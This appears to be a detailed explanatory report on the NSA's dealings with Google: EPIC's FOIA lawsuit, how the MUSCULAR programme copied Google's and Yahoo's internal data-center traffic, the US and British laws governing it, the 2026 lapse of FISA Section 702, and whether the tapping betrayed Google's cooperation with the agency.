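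The NSA had a strong legal position. FOIA doesn't require an agency to release information that another statute protects, and under Section 6 of the National Security Agency Act of 1959, no law can force the NSA to disclose its organization, its functions or anything about its activities. Courts had already ruled that the agency doesn't have to show that a disclosure would harm national security. The court therefore had to decide only whether confirming or denying that the NSA had the records EPIC requested would reveal something about an NSA activity.

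The NSA argued that confirming an agreement with Google would reveal that it considered the attack a threat to government systems, while denying one might lead adversaries to conclude that it had not been concerned. In the brief in EPIC's court file, government lawyers went further and wrote that the NSA would make such an agreement only if it saw potential harm to government systems. Taken literally, this means that if the press reports were right, the NSA helped Google at least partly because it thought the government was at risk too.

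EPIC argued that the NSA couldn't know that every record was exempt, since it had never searched for any. Letters that Google had sent on its own initiative, for example, might reveal little about the NSA. EPIC also complained that the agency's only evidence, Janosek's seven-page declaration, repeated the statute's wording seven times. In a 1979 case brought by the Church of Scientology, the same appeals court had rejected an NSA affidavit as too vague.

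The judges rejected all of EPIC's arguments, as the opinion on FindLaw shows. They held that a search would be pointless when the dispute was over whether the agency had to admit that records existed. A letter from Google in the NSA's files would be evidence of some contact between them, regardless of who had started it. Unlike the affidavit in the Scientology case, Janosek's declaration explained which NSA function was at stake and how an answer would reveal it. EPIC had also argued that secrecy made less sense for information assurance than for spying, but Section 6 doesn't distinguish between the agency's missions. The court's wording covers the NSA's relationship with "any private company", so the ruling also protects its dealings with companies other than Google.

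The court also gave a practical reason. If companies knew that a FOIA request could expose their approaches to the NSA, they "might hesitate or decline to contact the agency", and its defensive work would suffer. Judge Leon had also called this a serious concern. It is plausible, because according to Fox News, the Journal had reported that companies were already more reluctant to work with the NSA after the debate over domestic surveillance. But they were reluctant because they feared losing their customers' trust. Secrecy encourages companies to ask for help, but it also prevents their customers from judging the arrangement.

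Finally, EPIC argued that the partnership was already public knowledge. National newspapers had reported it, and Mike McConnell, a former NSA director, had written in the Post that collaboration between the agency and companies like Google was "inevitable". The court replied that only the agency could give up its protection, by officially acknowledging the relationship. Widespread press reports and a former director's opinion didn't count, so outsiders couldn't use them to make the NSA confirm an agreement.

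The NSA's release of Alexander's e-mails suggests that the agency could be less secretive and acknowledge some cooperation with Google without revealing what it knew about any particular threat. It cited the 1959 act to black out what appears to be an e-mail address, but left the names of Google's staff and the purpose of the meetings readable. The act had allowed it to withhold far more from EPIC. However, the two requests differed, and the e-mails don't cover whether the NSA found flaws in Google's products.

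EPIC had another case against the NSA at the time, which is easy to confuse with this one. On 4 February 2010, the day it requested the Google records, EPIC (2010) also sued the NSA and the National Security Council to obtain a presidential directive on national cybersecurity policy. The next day, IAPP reported in an item about the Google agreement that EPIC had filed a lawsuit about the NSA's role. EPIC sued over the Google records seven months later, and the 2012 ruling concerns only that suit.

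### How well supported each term is

In this table, "documented" means that a released government document supports the claim, "reported" means that journalists heard it from unnamed sources, and "inferred" means that an author deduced it.

| Alleged term | Source | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Google approached the NSA after the intrusion | Washington Post, summarized by AFP; Harris | Reported; the date is uncertain |
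| The NSA's general counsel drafted a CRADA in January 2010 | Wall Street Journal, cited by EPIC; Harris | Reported |
| Google signed the CRADA | Harris | Reported, without an exact date |
| The NSA could examine some data about the intrusion | Wall Street Journal, quoted by EPIC | Reported, as a term of the draft |
| The NSA could check Google's hardware and software for flaws | Washington Post, summarized by AFP; Harris | Reported in both accounts |
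| Google would share types of malicious code but no proprietary data | Washington Post, summarized by AFP | Reported |
| Google would provide information about traffic on its networks | Harris | Reported; kind and amount unknown |
| The NSA would share intelligence about foreign hackers | Harris | Reported |
| The NSA could not read users' e-mail | Washington Post, summarized by Infosecurity Magazine; Harris | Reported in both accounts, possibly from the same people |
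| Google and the NSA built a tool to monitor Google's network | Harris | Inferred, on weak grounds |
| Brin received a temporary clearance and a briefing on the intrusion | Harris | Reported |
| Google staff took part in the Enduring Security Framework | E-mails between Schmidt and Alexander and between Brin and Alexander | Documented, but separate from the 2010 agreement |

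## How did MUSCULAR collect Google's internal traffic?

The NSA and GCHQ copied all the traffic on certain fiber-optic lines in Britain. They kept the copy for a few days and sent NSA headquarters at Fort Meade, Maryland, the small part the NSA wanted. They could read Google's internal traffic because Google encrypted data only between its users and the edge of its own network. The leaked documents explain the processing fairly well, but nobody has shown that a company gave the agencies access to the lines, or published the name of one that did.

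### From the cable to Fort Meade

The agencies collected the traffic outside the United States, where the surveillance court has no jurisdiction, and ran the site together. According to an NSA slide, they decided together what to look for, and the "partner", presumably GCHQ, was due to take full control of the equipment.

The site took in whole data flows, not just the messages of suspects. It began with four Turmoil machines, each able to handle 2.5 gigabits per second, and an upgrade in May 2010 doubled the total capacity to 20 gigabits per second. At full capacity, the site would have taken in about 216 terabytes a day.

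GCHQ put all of this into a buffer, a temporary store that could hold three to five days of traffic, according to the Post's story in the Sun Journal. New traffic replaced the old. With a buffer, analysts who learn of a suspicious address on Thursday can still search for messages sent from it on Tuesday.

The NSA then had to make sense of the data. Google and Yahoo moved it between their data centers in their own formats and spread each transfer over several connections to speed it up. As *What are SIGADs starting with DS for?* explains, the NSA had to take these streams apart and separate users' data from the huge volume of traffic that machines exchange among themselves. The NSA's *WINDSTOP/2P System Highlights* (2013), slides with notes from the agency's weekly reporting, gives the example of Narchive, a format Yahoo used to transfer mail accounts. The NSA had to write "custom demultiplexers"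 for it, programs that split a combined stream into its parts.

Filters then sorted the decoded data. Some picked out material containing a selector, such as a target's e-mail address. Others, which the NSA called "defeats", discarded worthless material. The NSA's *SSO Collection Optimization* (2013), a slide deck on reducing the volume of data, lists four defeats for Google traffic, named adwords, bigtable, blogger_js and teragoogle. AdWords was Google's advertising system, and Bigtable is the database software that runs in its data centers. The NSA also tried to discard everything from Google's web crawler, the program that visits public web pages to index them.

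Data that passed the filters went to Fort Meade. The site had a daily allocation of 60 gigabytes in Pinwale, the NSA's database for the content of messages. At full capacity, the site would have taken in that much every 24 seconds. The lines were probably not always full, so this somewhat exaggerates the difference, but the NSA clearly kept only a tiny part of what the site copied.

This helps explain why the NSA and its critics described the same operation so differently. The Post wrote about "entire data flows", which accurately describes what the tap copied. NSA officials talked about valid foreign targets, which may fairly describe much of what analysts eventually read. A Google user with no connection to any target would still have had mail copied into a GCHQ buffer whenever Google moved it over the tapped line.

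### The sketch

The best-known MUSCULAR document is a hand-drawn sketch on a slide about "Google Cloud Exploitation". The Snowden Archive's record of the slide, the NSA's *MUSCULAR* (2013), dates it to 28 February 2013. The sketch shows the "Public Internet" and the "Google Cloud" meeting at Google's front-end server, where the artist noted that encryption is "added and removed here!" and drew a smiley face.

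When a user opened Gmail, the browser set up an encrypted connection with the front-end server. This server had to decrypt the request before Google could act on it, and it passed the request unencrypted to the machines behind it. The answer also came back unencrypted, and the front-end server encrypted it before sending it to the user. Google had turned on Gmail encryption for everyone after the Chinese intrusion, which kept a spy in the user's café from reading the mail, but a spy on a line between two data centers could still read it.

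The NSA therefore didn't have to break a cipher or steal a key to read this traffic. Whoever drew the smiley face seems pleased to have found a place without encryption. The sketch doesn't show where the tap was, since any line behind the front-end server would have worked.

The Post wrote that the NSA "had to circumvent gold standard security measures", and listed Google's round-the-clock guards, heat-sensitive cameras and biometric checks. These measures protect buildings, but the agencies collected the data outside the buildings, as it travelled between data centers.

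### Was the traffic really internal?

A tap on an ordinary internet cable would also have picked up a lot of Google traffic, so the claim that the agencies read Google's internal traffic needs separate evidence. Gellman argued on PBS NewsHour that the NSA had data in special formats that Google and Yahoo used only on their private networks, so the agency could not have seen them on the public internet.

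The Post published more slides on 4 November 2013 to support this. The Verge's *New evidence surfaces that nsa and ghcq tapped into google and yahoo* (2013) summarized the follow-up story and called the data formats in the slides "essentially a smoking gun". The Google example is a remote procedure call, a message one computer sends to have another carry out a task. Google used its own version of these calls only between its own machines.

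The slide with the captured message supports the Post's account. The NSA analysts labeled the message "Internal server-to-server authentication", and the name Gaia appears in it several times. Gaia is the sign-in system whose source code the Aurora intruders had reportedly copied. The analysts noted that a "hard selector" had triggered the capture. This probably means the message contained the address of someone the NSA was looking for, and the filters could find an address even inside Google's machine-to-machine traffic.

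Mike Hearn, an engineer who worked on account security at Google, confirmed what the slide showed. He wrote that the capture was "internal database replication traffic" for an anti-hacking system he had worked on for over two years, according to The Desk's *Google security techs on NSA hackers* (2013). Hearn was speaking for himself and not for Google, but he is named, had direct knowledge, and had no obvious reason to make his employer's security look worse than it was. The Desk's own explanation is less reliable. It describes Hearn's system as technology to stop hackers from decrypting traffic between Google's servers, which the NSA then got around. Hearn's statement suggests instead that the system protected users' accounts and that its data crossed the link unencrypted.

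The formats show that the traffic was internal, but they don't prove that the agencies took it from a cable. An intruder on one of Google's servers could have copied the same messages. The Yahoo notes make an intrusion of that kind unlikely, at least for Yahoo. The NSA didn't know why Yahoo was moving the accounts and couldn't predict which account would move next. Somebody with control of Yahoo's servers, or with a helpful contact inside the company, could probably have found out, so the agency seems to have been watching from outside.

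There's a similar hint for Google in the heading above the captured message, "Serendipity - New Protocols". The analysts apparently came across the format by luck, which would be odd if Google had explained its internal formats to the NSA while the two were working together on the Chinese intrusion.

### What the numbers count

In the 30 days before 9 January 2013, the site sent 181,280,466 new records to Fort Meade, or about six million a day. According to the Post, the records ranged from metadata, such as who wrote to whom and when, to text, audio and video.

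The figure more likely counts only metadata. *What are SIGADs starting with DS for?* quotes an NSA FAQ about Boundless Informant, the agency's tool for measuring its own collection. When the FAQ was written, the tool counted only metadata records and didn't yet include MUSCULAR. If the January figure came from this tool, the NSA must have added MUSCULAR later, and it could have changed the counting rules too. If the rules stayed the same, the figure means 181 million metadata records, not e-mails or people. A single message or login could produce a record, so one active user could account for many.

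The Post also reported that the British operators let the NSA contribute 100,000 selectors, more than twice the number in use under PRISM. One person can have several addresses, so 100,000 selectors doesn't mean 100,000 targets. The figure also excludes any selectors that GCHQ added for itself.

The Post found it hard to see how 100,000 selectors could produce millions of records a day. Each would have to produce about 60 on average. One possible explanation is that the NSA gathered metadata more broadly than content. Its weekly notes treat the two separately, saying that cutting back on Yahoo mail "would not impact metadata extraction". In a public statement on 31 October, the NSA (2013) also said that analysts use metadata to find a target's selector when they don't have one. This would be hard to do if the agency collected metadata only on people whose selectors it already had. The MUSCULAR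 slide also mentions "IP subnet promotion", which may mean picking out traffic from whole ranges of network addresses. Broader metadata collection would explain the numbers better than selectors alone, but none of this proves that the NSA collected metadata in bulk from Google's links.

The best figures for content are in the February 2013 notes on Yahoo mail. Narchive transfers took up 15 of the site's 60 gigabytes a day, or a quarter. The NSA checked the original sending dates of about 10,000 of these messages and found that 11 percent were less than a month old and nearly three fifths were more than six months old. So mail older than six months made up roughly 15 percent of the site's daily content.

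The agency's volume-reduction team wanted to stop forwarding this older mail to Fort Meade. The team called the site "lucrative" and wanted to use the space for more recent material, particularly because an upgrade planned for the summer of 2013 would probably have doubled the Narchive traffic. The argument for keeping the older mail was that entire mailboxes gave "a retrospective look at target activity" and came with their attachments. The team replied that the transfers were too unpredictable to rely on, and that the NSA could get the same data "on demand" through the legal route. This means that for known targets, at least, some of what MUSCULAR collected duplicated what the NSA could already demand from Yahoo.

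MUSCULAR was much smaller than INCENSER, another cable-tapping operation that the NSA ran with GCHQ. INCENSER produced about 14 billion metadata records a month, 77 times as many as MUSCULAR. Both belonged to a group of programs called WINDSTOP, which the NSA ran with its British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand partners.

The number of records is a poor guide to how useful a program was, though. One NSA slide ranks the sources that contributed to the President's Daily Brief, the intelligence summary for the president, in the first months of 2010. INCENSER was eleventh and the GCHQ collection that included MUSCULAR was fifteenth, a much smaller difference than the one in volume. The comparison is imperfect because the GCHQ collection had other parts and the record counts are from almost three years later.

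### What did the NSA deny?

The NSA issued several statements in the two days after the story appeared but never denied in them that it copied traffic between Google's data centers.

Alexander came closest on 30 October, when he said that he didn't know what the report was, but that the NSA was "not authorized" to do this and had to "go through a court process", as PBS reported. He had been asked about databases, and his answer fits PRISM, which does involve a court. But it was wrong as a description of everything the NSA did with Google's data, because the label on the captured Google message lists Executive Order 12333 as the authority for collecting it, and collection under that order doesn't involve a court.

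The NSA's written statement later that day, which Techdirt's *NSA Issues Non-Denial Denial Of Infiltrating Google & Yahoo's Networks* quotes, was more careful. The agency said it was "not true" that it used the executive order to get around the limits in surveillance law, and also "not true" that it collected "vast quantities" of Americans' data "from this type of collection". The Office of the Director of National Intelligence made a similar denial about getting around the law, according to a later version of the Post's story in Equipo Nizkor's *NSA infiltrates links to Yahoo, Google data centers worldwide, Snowden documents say* (2013).

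The denial about getting around the law concerns the NSA's motive. The agency could have tapped the links and sincerely believed that it was using the order for its proper purpose. The denial about Americans' data depends on what counts as "vast" and, quite possibly, on what counts as collecting, since data that sat in a GCHQ buffer for three days might not qualify. It also doesn't cover the data of non-Americans, who make up most of Google's users.

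Emptywheel's *NSA Non-Denial Denial 241,352,052* suggested that the NSA might be objecting to the reference to the executive order because it had used some other authority, such as a company's voluntary cooperation. That was a reasonable guess at the time, but the slide with the captured message, which came out on 4 November, makes it less likely.

The statement of 31 October is the most informative. The NSA complained that recent press articles had misstated facts, but didn't identify any. It said that it collects the communications of its targets "irrespective of the provider that carries them", and that American providers' traffic uses "the same information super highways" as everyone else's. It added that it tries to remove irrelevant data, including that of innocent foreigners, as early in the process as possible, which an agency would need to do only if it took in such data. The statement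 is close to a general description of MUSCULAR, though the NSA never mentioned the program, and it's hard to see why the agency would have written it if the Post had simply been wrong about the links.

GCHQ said it was aware of the story and had no comment, according to TRANSCEND Media Service's *Reports That NSA Taps into Google and Yahoo Data Hubs Infuriate Tech*. Yahoo's reply was as narrow as the NSA's. The company said it had not given any government agency access to its data centers, which the Post had not accused it of doing.

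### Which company gave access to the lines?

The main suspect in the press was Level 3, an American company that ran one of the world's largest internet backbones. On 31 October the New York Times reported that Level 3 provided the cables between Google's data centers. Level 3 responded that it complied with the law in each country, and that governments seeking help with security investigations generally "prohibit disclosure of the assistance provided". Techdirt's *Was Level 3 The Weak Link That Gave The Feds A Way* took this as a strong hint that the company was involved, because Level 3 had flatly denied an earlier report that it helped American agencies spy on Germans.

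The contrast is suggestive but weak evidence. A company under secrecy orders in several countries has good reason to give the same vague answer to every question, and its lawyers may have become more cautious after the first denial.

The Times returned to the subject on 25 November under the headline *N.S.A. May Have Hit Internet Companies at a Weak Spot* (reproduced by La Quadrature du Net). It wrote that it was "impossible to say for certain" how the NSA got the data. Its sources believed that the agencies had tapped the cables, but they named Verizon, BT and Vodafone as owners of such cables as well as Level 3. BizWest (2013), a business newspaper in Level 3's home state of Colorado, went further than the Times had when it headed its summary *N.Y. Times: NSA tapped into Level 3's cables*.

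Level 3 responded that it gave governments access to customer data only when the law of the country where the data was located compelled it to. If the tap was on a Level 3 line in Britain, the company could have obeyed an order under British law without contradicting this statement. The statement would also be true if Level 3 had nothing to do with MUSCULAR. GCHQ reportedly had arrangements with all four companies, so its arrangement with Level 3 doesn't point to that company in particular.

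More is known about the company behind INCENSER, a program that drew its data from an access point in Cornwall code-named Nigella. The Intercept (2014) reported, from leaked documents, that GCHQ's partner there was the British firm Cable & Wireless. A GCHQ employee worked full time inside the company from February 2009, and the British government paid the company more than £5 million as part of an annual lease for access to the cables. Vodafone, which bought the firm in 2012, said after the story came out that it didn't go beyond what the law required.

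However, the cable at Nigella belonged to an Indian competitor of Cable & Wireless, Reliance Communications, and Cable & Wireless appears to have helped GCHQ get at Reliance's traffic. This further weakens the case against Level 3. Even if Google's traffic ran over a Level 3 cable, a different company that handled the cable along its route could have given GCHQ access. No published document connects Cable & Wireless to the Google links, so its involvement in INCENSER doesn't show that it was involved in MUSCULAR.

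Google didn't know how MUSCULAR collected its internal traffic either. Stanford CIS's *How the NSA Almost Killed the Internet* quotes Richard Salgado, Google's director of information security and law enforcement, as saying "We're still guessing" and that the company had "no idea" where the NSA got some of the information.

### The site, Google's share and the start date

The slides place the site in the United Kingdom but don't name a town, a building or a cable. A site there could only collect traffic that passed through Britain. It would probably have missed a copy that Google sent from, say, Oregon to Taiwan, unless the agencies had similar access elsewhere. The Post's first story referred to "interception points" in the plural, but the published documents describe only one MUSCULAR site.

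It's also unclear how much of the data came from Google. The figure of 181 million records is a count for the whole program, though the Post attributed all of them to the internal networks of Google and Yahoo. GCHQ's targeting software for MUSCULAR also handled Microsoft accounts and general e-mail addresses, so some of the records may have come from ordinary internet traffic that passed through the same site. Yahoo's Narchive mail made up a quarter of the content collected, but no published figure breaks down the rest, so Google's internal traffic could have been most of it or very little.

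The captured Google message narrows down the start date a little. Its time stamp appears to read 17 July 2012, almost six months before the January 2013 accounting. The capture site's designator isn't legible on the published slide, so the link to MUSCULAR is inferred from the rest of the deck. If the message did come from MUSCULAR, the agencies were reading some of Google's internal traffic by the summer of 2012. The analysts still regarded the format as new when they made the slide, which is a reason to doubt that they had been reading this kind of traffic since 2009. They could have learned to decode other Google formats earlier.

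## Under what law could the NSA tap an American company's links?

The NSA collected Google's internal traffic under Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981 and which governs most of the agency's collection abroad. The order requires no court approval for a tap like this one, and nobody has to tell the company. In 2008 Congress created another way to collect email from the same accounts, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). It is the legal basis of PRISM, and under it the company receives a demand and can contest it. GCHQ needed separate authority under British law because the tap was in Britain.

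### Two routes to one mailbox

Suppose the NSA wants to read the Gmail account of a foreign diplomat in Cairo. Under PRISM, the process starts before the diplomat is chosen as a target. Once a year, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence send the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court a certification that sets out how the agencies will choose targets, handle Americans' information and search what they collect. The court can approve it for up to a year or order changes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The government then sends Google a directive, a binding order to help. Analysts can then add the diplomat's address to their selectors, and Google has to hand over his mail.

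The judges never see the diplomat's name. The court approves the rules for choosing targets and leaves the choice to the agencies, which had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The Post's story in the Sun Journal overstated the court's role when it said companies turn over data matching "court-approved search terms". The rules bar agencies from targeting American citizens anywhere, anyone located in the United States, or a foreigner as a way of reaching an American, according to Malay Mail (2026).

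Google can challenge a directive in the surveillance court, but its chances would be poor. Yahoo refused to comply with one issued under the law that preceded Section 702, and in 2008 the court ordered it to obey. The Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026), a briefing from an advocacy group, puts the fines for refusing at $250,000 a day or more. Still, the company can put its argument before a judge, and its lawyers know what the government is demanding.

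If the NSA picks up the diplomat's mail from a cable abroad instead, it needs no certification or directive. It follows procedures that the attorney general has approved, which the agency said protect Americans' privacy at every stage from targeting to dissemination, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NSA reportedly collecting data secretly from Google, Yahoo*. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee in 2013, acknowledged that Congress did little to oversee collection under the order.

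The surveillance court has no authority over such a tap because Congress's 1978 definition of "electronic surveillance" doesn't cover it. The definition covers intercepting a cable communication if one end is in the United States and the interception happens there. It covers a tap abroad only if the agency is deliberately targeting a particular American who is in the United States. The MUSCULAR site was abroad, and the NSA says its targets are foreigners.

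### One message in four places

When an American in Ohio e-mails a friend in Texas, Google might store the message in Iowa and copy it to a data center in Finland over a line that passes through Britain. The legal rules for intercepting it change along the way, although neither person has done anything to change them.

| Where an agency could take the message | American authority | Who approves | Would Google know? |
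|---|---|---|---|
| Google's servers in Iowa | Section 702 for a foreign target abroad; an individual court order for a target in the US | The surveillance court | Yes |
| A cable inside the United States | The same | The surveillance court | Not if another company runs the cable and receives the directive |
| The line through Britain | Executive Order 12333; GCHQ also needs a British warrant | No American court; a British minister | No |
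| Google's servers in Finland | Section 702, through a directive to Google; Executive Order 12333 for a secret intrusion | The surveillance court for the directive; no court for the intrusion | Only if it receives a directive |

In the United States, the NSA has to try to avoid collecting this message. According to Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April*, the court checks that the agency's procedures are designed to prevent it from intentionally collecting purely domestic communications. On the line through Britain, the NSA may presume that anyone using a foreign data link is a foreigner, according to the Post. An analyst who learns that the sender is American has to drop this presumption and apply the attorney general's procedures, but by then the agencies have already copied the message.

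The presumption made sense when a person whose words crossed a foreign cable was usually abroad, or talking to somebody who was. It works badly for replication traffic, because Google's software decides where the copies go. It is also wrong about the traffic's owner, since Google is an American corporation and both FISA and the executive order treat it as a "United States person". The NSA presumably regarded the user as its target and Google as the carrier.

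### The 2011 ruling

In October 2011, Judge John Bates of the surveillance court ruled on a similar problem with the NSA's collection from cables inside the United States under Section 702. The agency's equipment couldn't always separate a message from others travelling with it, such as those listed together on a user's inbox page. If one message contained a selector, the NSA collected them all. The court estimated that the cable collection as a whole brought in tens of thousands of purely domestic communications a year.

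Bates held that the NSA's handling of these bundles violated FISA and the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans against unreasonable searches. The Post's statement that he had found the program illegal is a little too broad. Bates gave the agency a month to fix the problem or stop this part of the collection, and he approved revised procedures that November.

Google's and Yahoo's links carried much bigger bundles, since a whole mailbox could cross at once. But Bates was reviewing a certification under Section 702, and the NSA didn't need one for a tap in Britain. The Fourth Amendment still gives Americans' mail some protection abroad, but somebody has to bring a case, which is very hard when the tap is secret. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the government was likely to intercept their communications.

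### The British side

At the time, GCHQ usually tapped cables under Section 8(4) of the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000. It allowed a minister to issue a warrant for "external" communications, meaning those sent or received outside the British Islands. The warrant didn't have to name a person or an address. A certificate described in general terms what analysts could examine, and no judge approved either document. The government could require a telecommunications company to help, and it was a crime for the company's staff to reveal the warrant. Neither government has published a warrant for the MUSCULAR site, so we can only infer, though fairly safely, that GCHQ relied on this power.

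The act had extra safeguards for people in the British Islands, whose messages analysts generally couldn't search for under such a warrant alone, but these didn't cover the sender in Ohio. The Ohio message fell outside the stricter rules of both countries, because American law treated the tap as foreign based on its location, while British law treated the message as external based on where its sender and recipient were.

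The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2021, in *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom*, that the Section 8(4) system violated the right to privacy. Its main objections were that ministers approved the warrants without independent review and that applications didn't have to describe the types of selectors. The court accepted that a country may intercept communications in bulk if the safeguards are adequate.

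By then, Parliament had replaced the system with the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. A bulk interception warrant now needs the approval of both a minister and a judicial commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge. Its main purpose must be to obtain overseas-related communications or data about them, and it lasts six months unless renewed. This is an improvement, but GCHQ could still obtain such a warrant for a cable carrying a company's internal traffic. If somebody else operates the cable, the company that owns the traffic has no right to be told about the warrant.

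### Did the NSA avoid limits that Congress had set?

The Washington Post wrote that collecting content on this scale would be illegal inside the United States, and that the NSA gained looser rules and less oversight by working abroad. John Schindler, a former NSA analyst who often defended the agency, partly agreed. He said NSA lawyers worked out how to "maximize collection by exploiting every loophole" while staying within the law, and that Executive Order 12333 was less restrictive than FISA. Patrick Leahy, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, said he would ask what legal authority the government was using, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Google 'outraged' by NSA targeting of international data centers*.

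The NSA denied that it used the executive order to get around FISA, and it had a decent legal argument. Congress deliberately made FISA's coverage depend on where the collection takes place, and it kept most foreign taps outside FISA when it added Section 702 in 2008. An agency that taps a cable in Britain to spy on foreigners is arguably using the order as intended.

Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Intelligence Committee, told the Post that 35 years earlier, countries had their own telecommunications systems, so the line between foreign and domestic collection was clear. By 2013, an American company might send a copy of an American's email abroad as a backup. The NSA could therefore comply with the statute and still collect messages that Congress had meant to protect.

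The critics are right about this effect, but the evidence on motive is weaker. In its notes on Yahoo's mail transfers, the NSA treated the legal route as the more dependable source for known targets, which doesn't fit well with the idea that it set up MUSCULAR to escape the court. Cable collection had other advantages, including metadata that could reveal targets the NSA didn't yet know about. But convenience and looser rules could both have motivated the program, and the published documents don't show how much each mattered.

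### New rules for collection abroad

In 2014, President Obama issued a directive, PPD-28, that limited how agencies could use signals intelligence collected in bulk and gave foreigners some privacy protection. The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14086* (2022) replaced most of it. Signals intelligence must now be necessary for a recognized intelligence priority and proportionate to it. Agencies must prefer targeted collection and may collect in bulk only when they can't reasonably get the information otherwise. People in approved foreign countries, including those of the European Union, can complain and have a special court review their case.

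These limits cover both routes. The NSA (2023) requires its staff to follow the resulting procedures in all signals intelligence under Executive Order 12333, and Brookings notes that they also apply to Section 702. A president can revoke the limits because Congress didn't pass them.

Later US rules probably wouldn't have stopped MUSCULAR. The 2022 executive order exempts data from its limits on bulk collection if an agency collects the data without search terms, uses it only for the first technical phase of targeted collection, and deletes it soon afterwards. The buffer at the MUSCULAR site might well qualify. If the NSA also collected metadata broadly, that would be harder to justify. The order doesn't bind GCHQ or require anyone to notify a company whose links are tapped.

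### Which companies the government can compel

In April 2024 Congress widened the range of companies that must help with surveillance under Section 702. Before that, the law covered telecommunications carriers, e-mail and cloud providers, and other communication services with access to their customers' messages. The surveillance court had ruled in 2022 that one unnamed company was not covered, and an appeals court agreed the next year. Press reports said the company ran a data center.

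Congress responded by adding any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, with a few exceptions, such as hotels, homes and restaurants. Critics said the change could cover a landlord or a maintenance contractor. The Justice Department promised to apply it only to the kind of company in the court case, but the promise isn't part of the statute.

If a company rents space in someone else's data center, the government could serve the directive on the landlord and require secrecy, so the tenant might not find out. A tenant that doesn't know about the directive can't object to it, and the company's ability to object was the main difference between the Section 702 route and MUSCULAR.

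### The lapse of Section 702 in 2026

Section 702 came up for renewal in April 2026. Many members of Congress wanted agencies to get a warrant before searching the collected data for Americans' messages, and the House refused to extend the law unchanged. On 17 April, Congress extended it to the end of the month, according to *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities*, a law firm's note for communications providers. A second short extension ran to 12 June.

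The House passed a three-year renewal on 29 April by 235 votes to 191. The bill added reviews of the FBI's searches but apparently no warrant requirement, and a Senate vote to take it up failed 47–52 on 5 June, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* By then, Democrats were also refusing to support an extension because President Trump had picked Bill Pulte, a housing official with no known national security experience, as acting director of national intelligence. A last temporary extension failed in the House by 198 votes to 218, according to AP's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026).

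All of FISA's Title VII, including Section 702 and the 2024 definition, was automatically repealed on 12 June. It still governs directives already in force. The surveillance court had approved new certifications on 17 March, so collection can continue until March 2027, and companies that comply keep their protection from lawsuits. Senator Chuck Grassley warned that this was "not a certainty" and predicted litigation, according to Shutt's *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves*. The 2008 Yahoo ruling makes his fear look exaggerated. In November, the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected, according to Banner and Backbone.

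As of mid-November 2026, Congress hadn't decided whether to restore the law through the annual defense bill. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reported that Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wanted to renew it before the newly elected Congress took over, because he expected the new Congress to pass a very different law.

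None of this affects collection under Executive Order 12333, which the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, said would continue unchanged if Section 702 lapsed. The order now matters more in one respect, because Title VII also included Section 704, which since 2008 had required a court order to target an American abroad. Without Section 704, new operations of this kind are governed largely by the executive order's own requirement that the attorney general approve them.

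### What this means for a company with data centers abroad

Moving data abroad doesn't put it beyond the reach of American legal demands. A directive goes to the company, and if the company can retrieve a mailbox from Finland, the government can probably make it hand the mailbox over. Storing data abroad, even as a second copy for reliability, also adds legal exposure, because the NSA may collect it under the executive order and it becomes subject to the laws of the country that hosts it and every country its traffic crosses.

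The company can't contest a tap it doesn't know about, as it could a directive, so its practical defense is encryption. In 2013 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, advised companies to encrypt the connections between their facilities, and possibly those between machines inside a data center. But link encryption doesn't protect against a directive, because the company has the keys and can read the data at either end.

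Once the certifications expire in March 2027, the government could rely more on secret collection. Without a renewal, it would generally need an individual court order for each target whose mail it wants to collect inside the United States. It would have to show probable cause that the person is a foreign power or its agent, and it probably couldn't do that for many of the roughly 350,000 current targets. That would make tapping cables abroad more attractive. Grassley and Tom Cotton, the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, have already urged the administration to find other ways to collect on these targets and, if necessary, to draft an executive order to fill the gap. An administration official told The Washington Times (2026) in June that Trump didn't plan to issue one, because it would have "serious limitations" and couldn't fully replace the law.

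## Was MUSCULAR a breach of trust by the agency that had helped Google?

The NSA was probably reading some of Google's internal traffic, without Google's knowledge, while Google employees were helping the agency with a security program. Nothing published so far shows that the NSA broke a promise to Google, or that it used what Google told it about the Chinese intrusion to tap the company's links. Whether the tapping was a breach of trust depends on what Google could fairly expect from an agency that both protects networks and spies on them.

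### Betrayal

Google's chief legal officer, David Drummond, said the company was "outraged" at how far the government had apparently gone to copy traffic on Google's private network, according to DW's *NSA 'hacked Google, Yahoo data'* (2013). He added that Google did not give any government access to its systems and called for urgent reform. International Business Times' *Google Engineers To NSA* reported that Eric Schmidt, who had exchanged friendly e-mails with the NSA's director the year before, criticized the agency in a Wall Street Journal interview a few days later.

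Google's security engineers were blunter. Two of them cursed the agencies in public posts, which Techdirt collected in *Pissed Off Google Security Guys Issue FU To NSA* (2013). Brandon Downey wrote that he had spent ten years protecting Google's users, and compared himself to a hobbit who comes home from destroying the Ring to find the NSA chopping down the village's favorite tree. Mike Hearn, a British engineer who recognized his own system in the leaked slides, thought GCHQ was even worse than the NSA. He objected mainly that the agencies had bypassed "skeptical judges", appeals and rules of evidence. Hearn called this illegal, which goes too far, since GCHQ probably had a minister's warrant, but he was right that no judge had reviewed the tap.

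Their anger is understandable. Google had gone to the NSA as the victim of foreign spies and had reportedly agreed to let it examine evidence from the break-in and check Google's products for flaws. PRISM already gave the NSA a legal way to demand a target's mail, so Google could reasonably have expected the agency to use it rather than secretly copy the company's internal traffic. The NSA knew about both the cooperation and the tap, but Google didn't know about the tap and so couldn't consider it when deciding how far to trust the agency.

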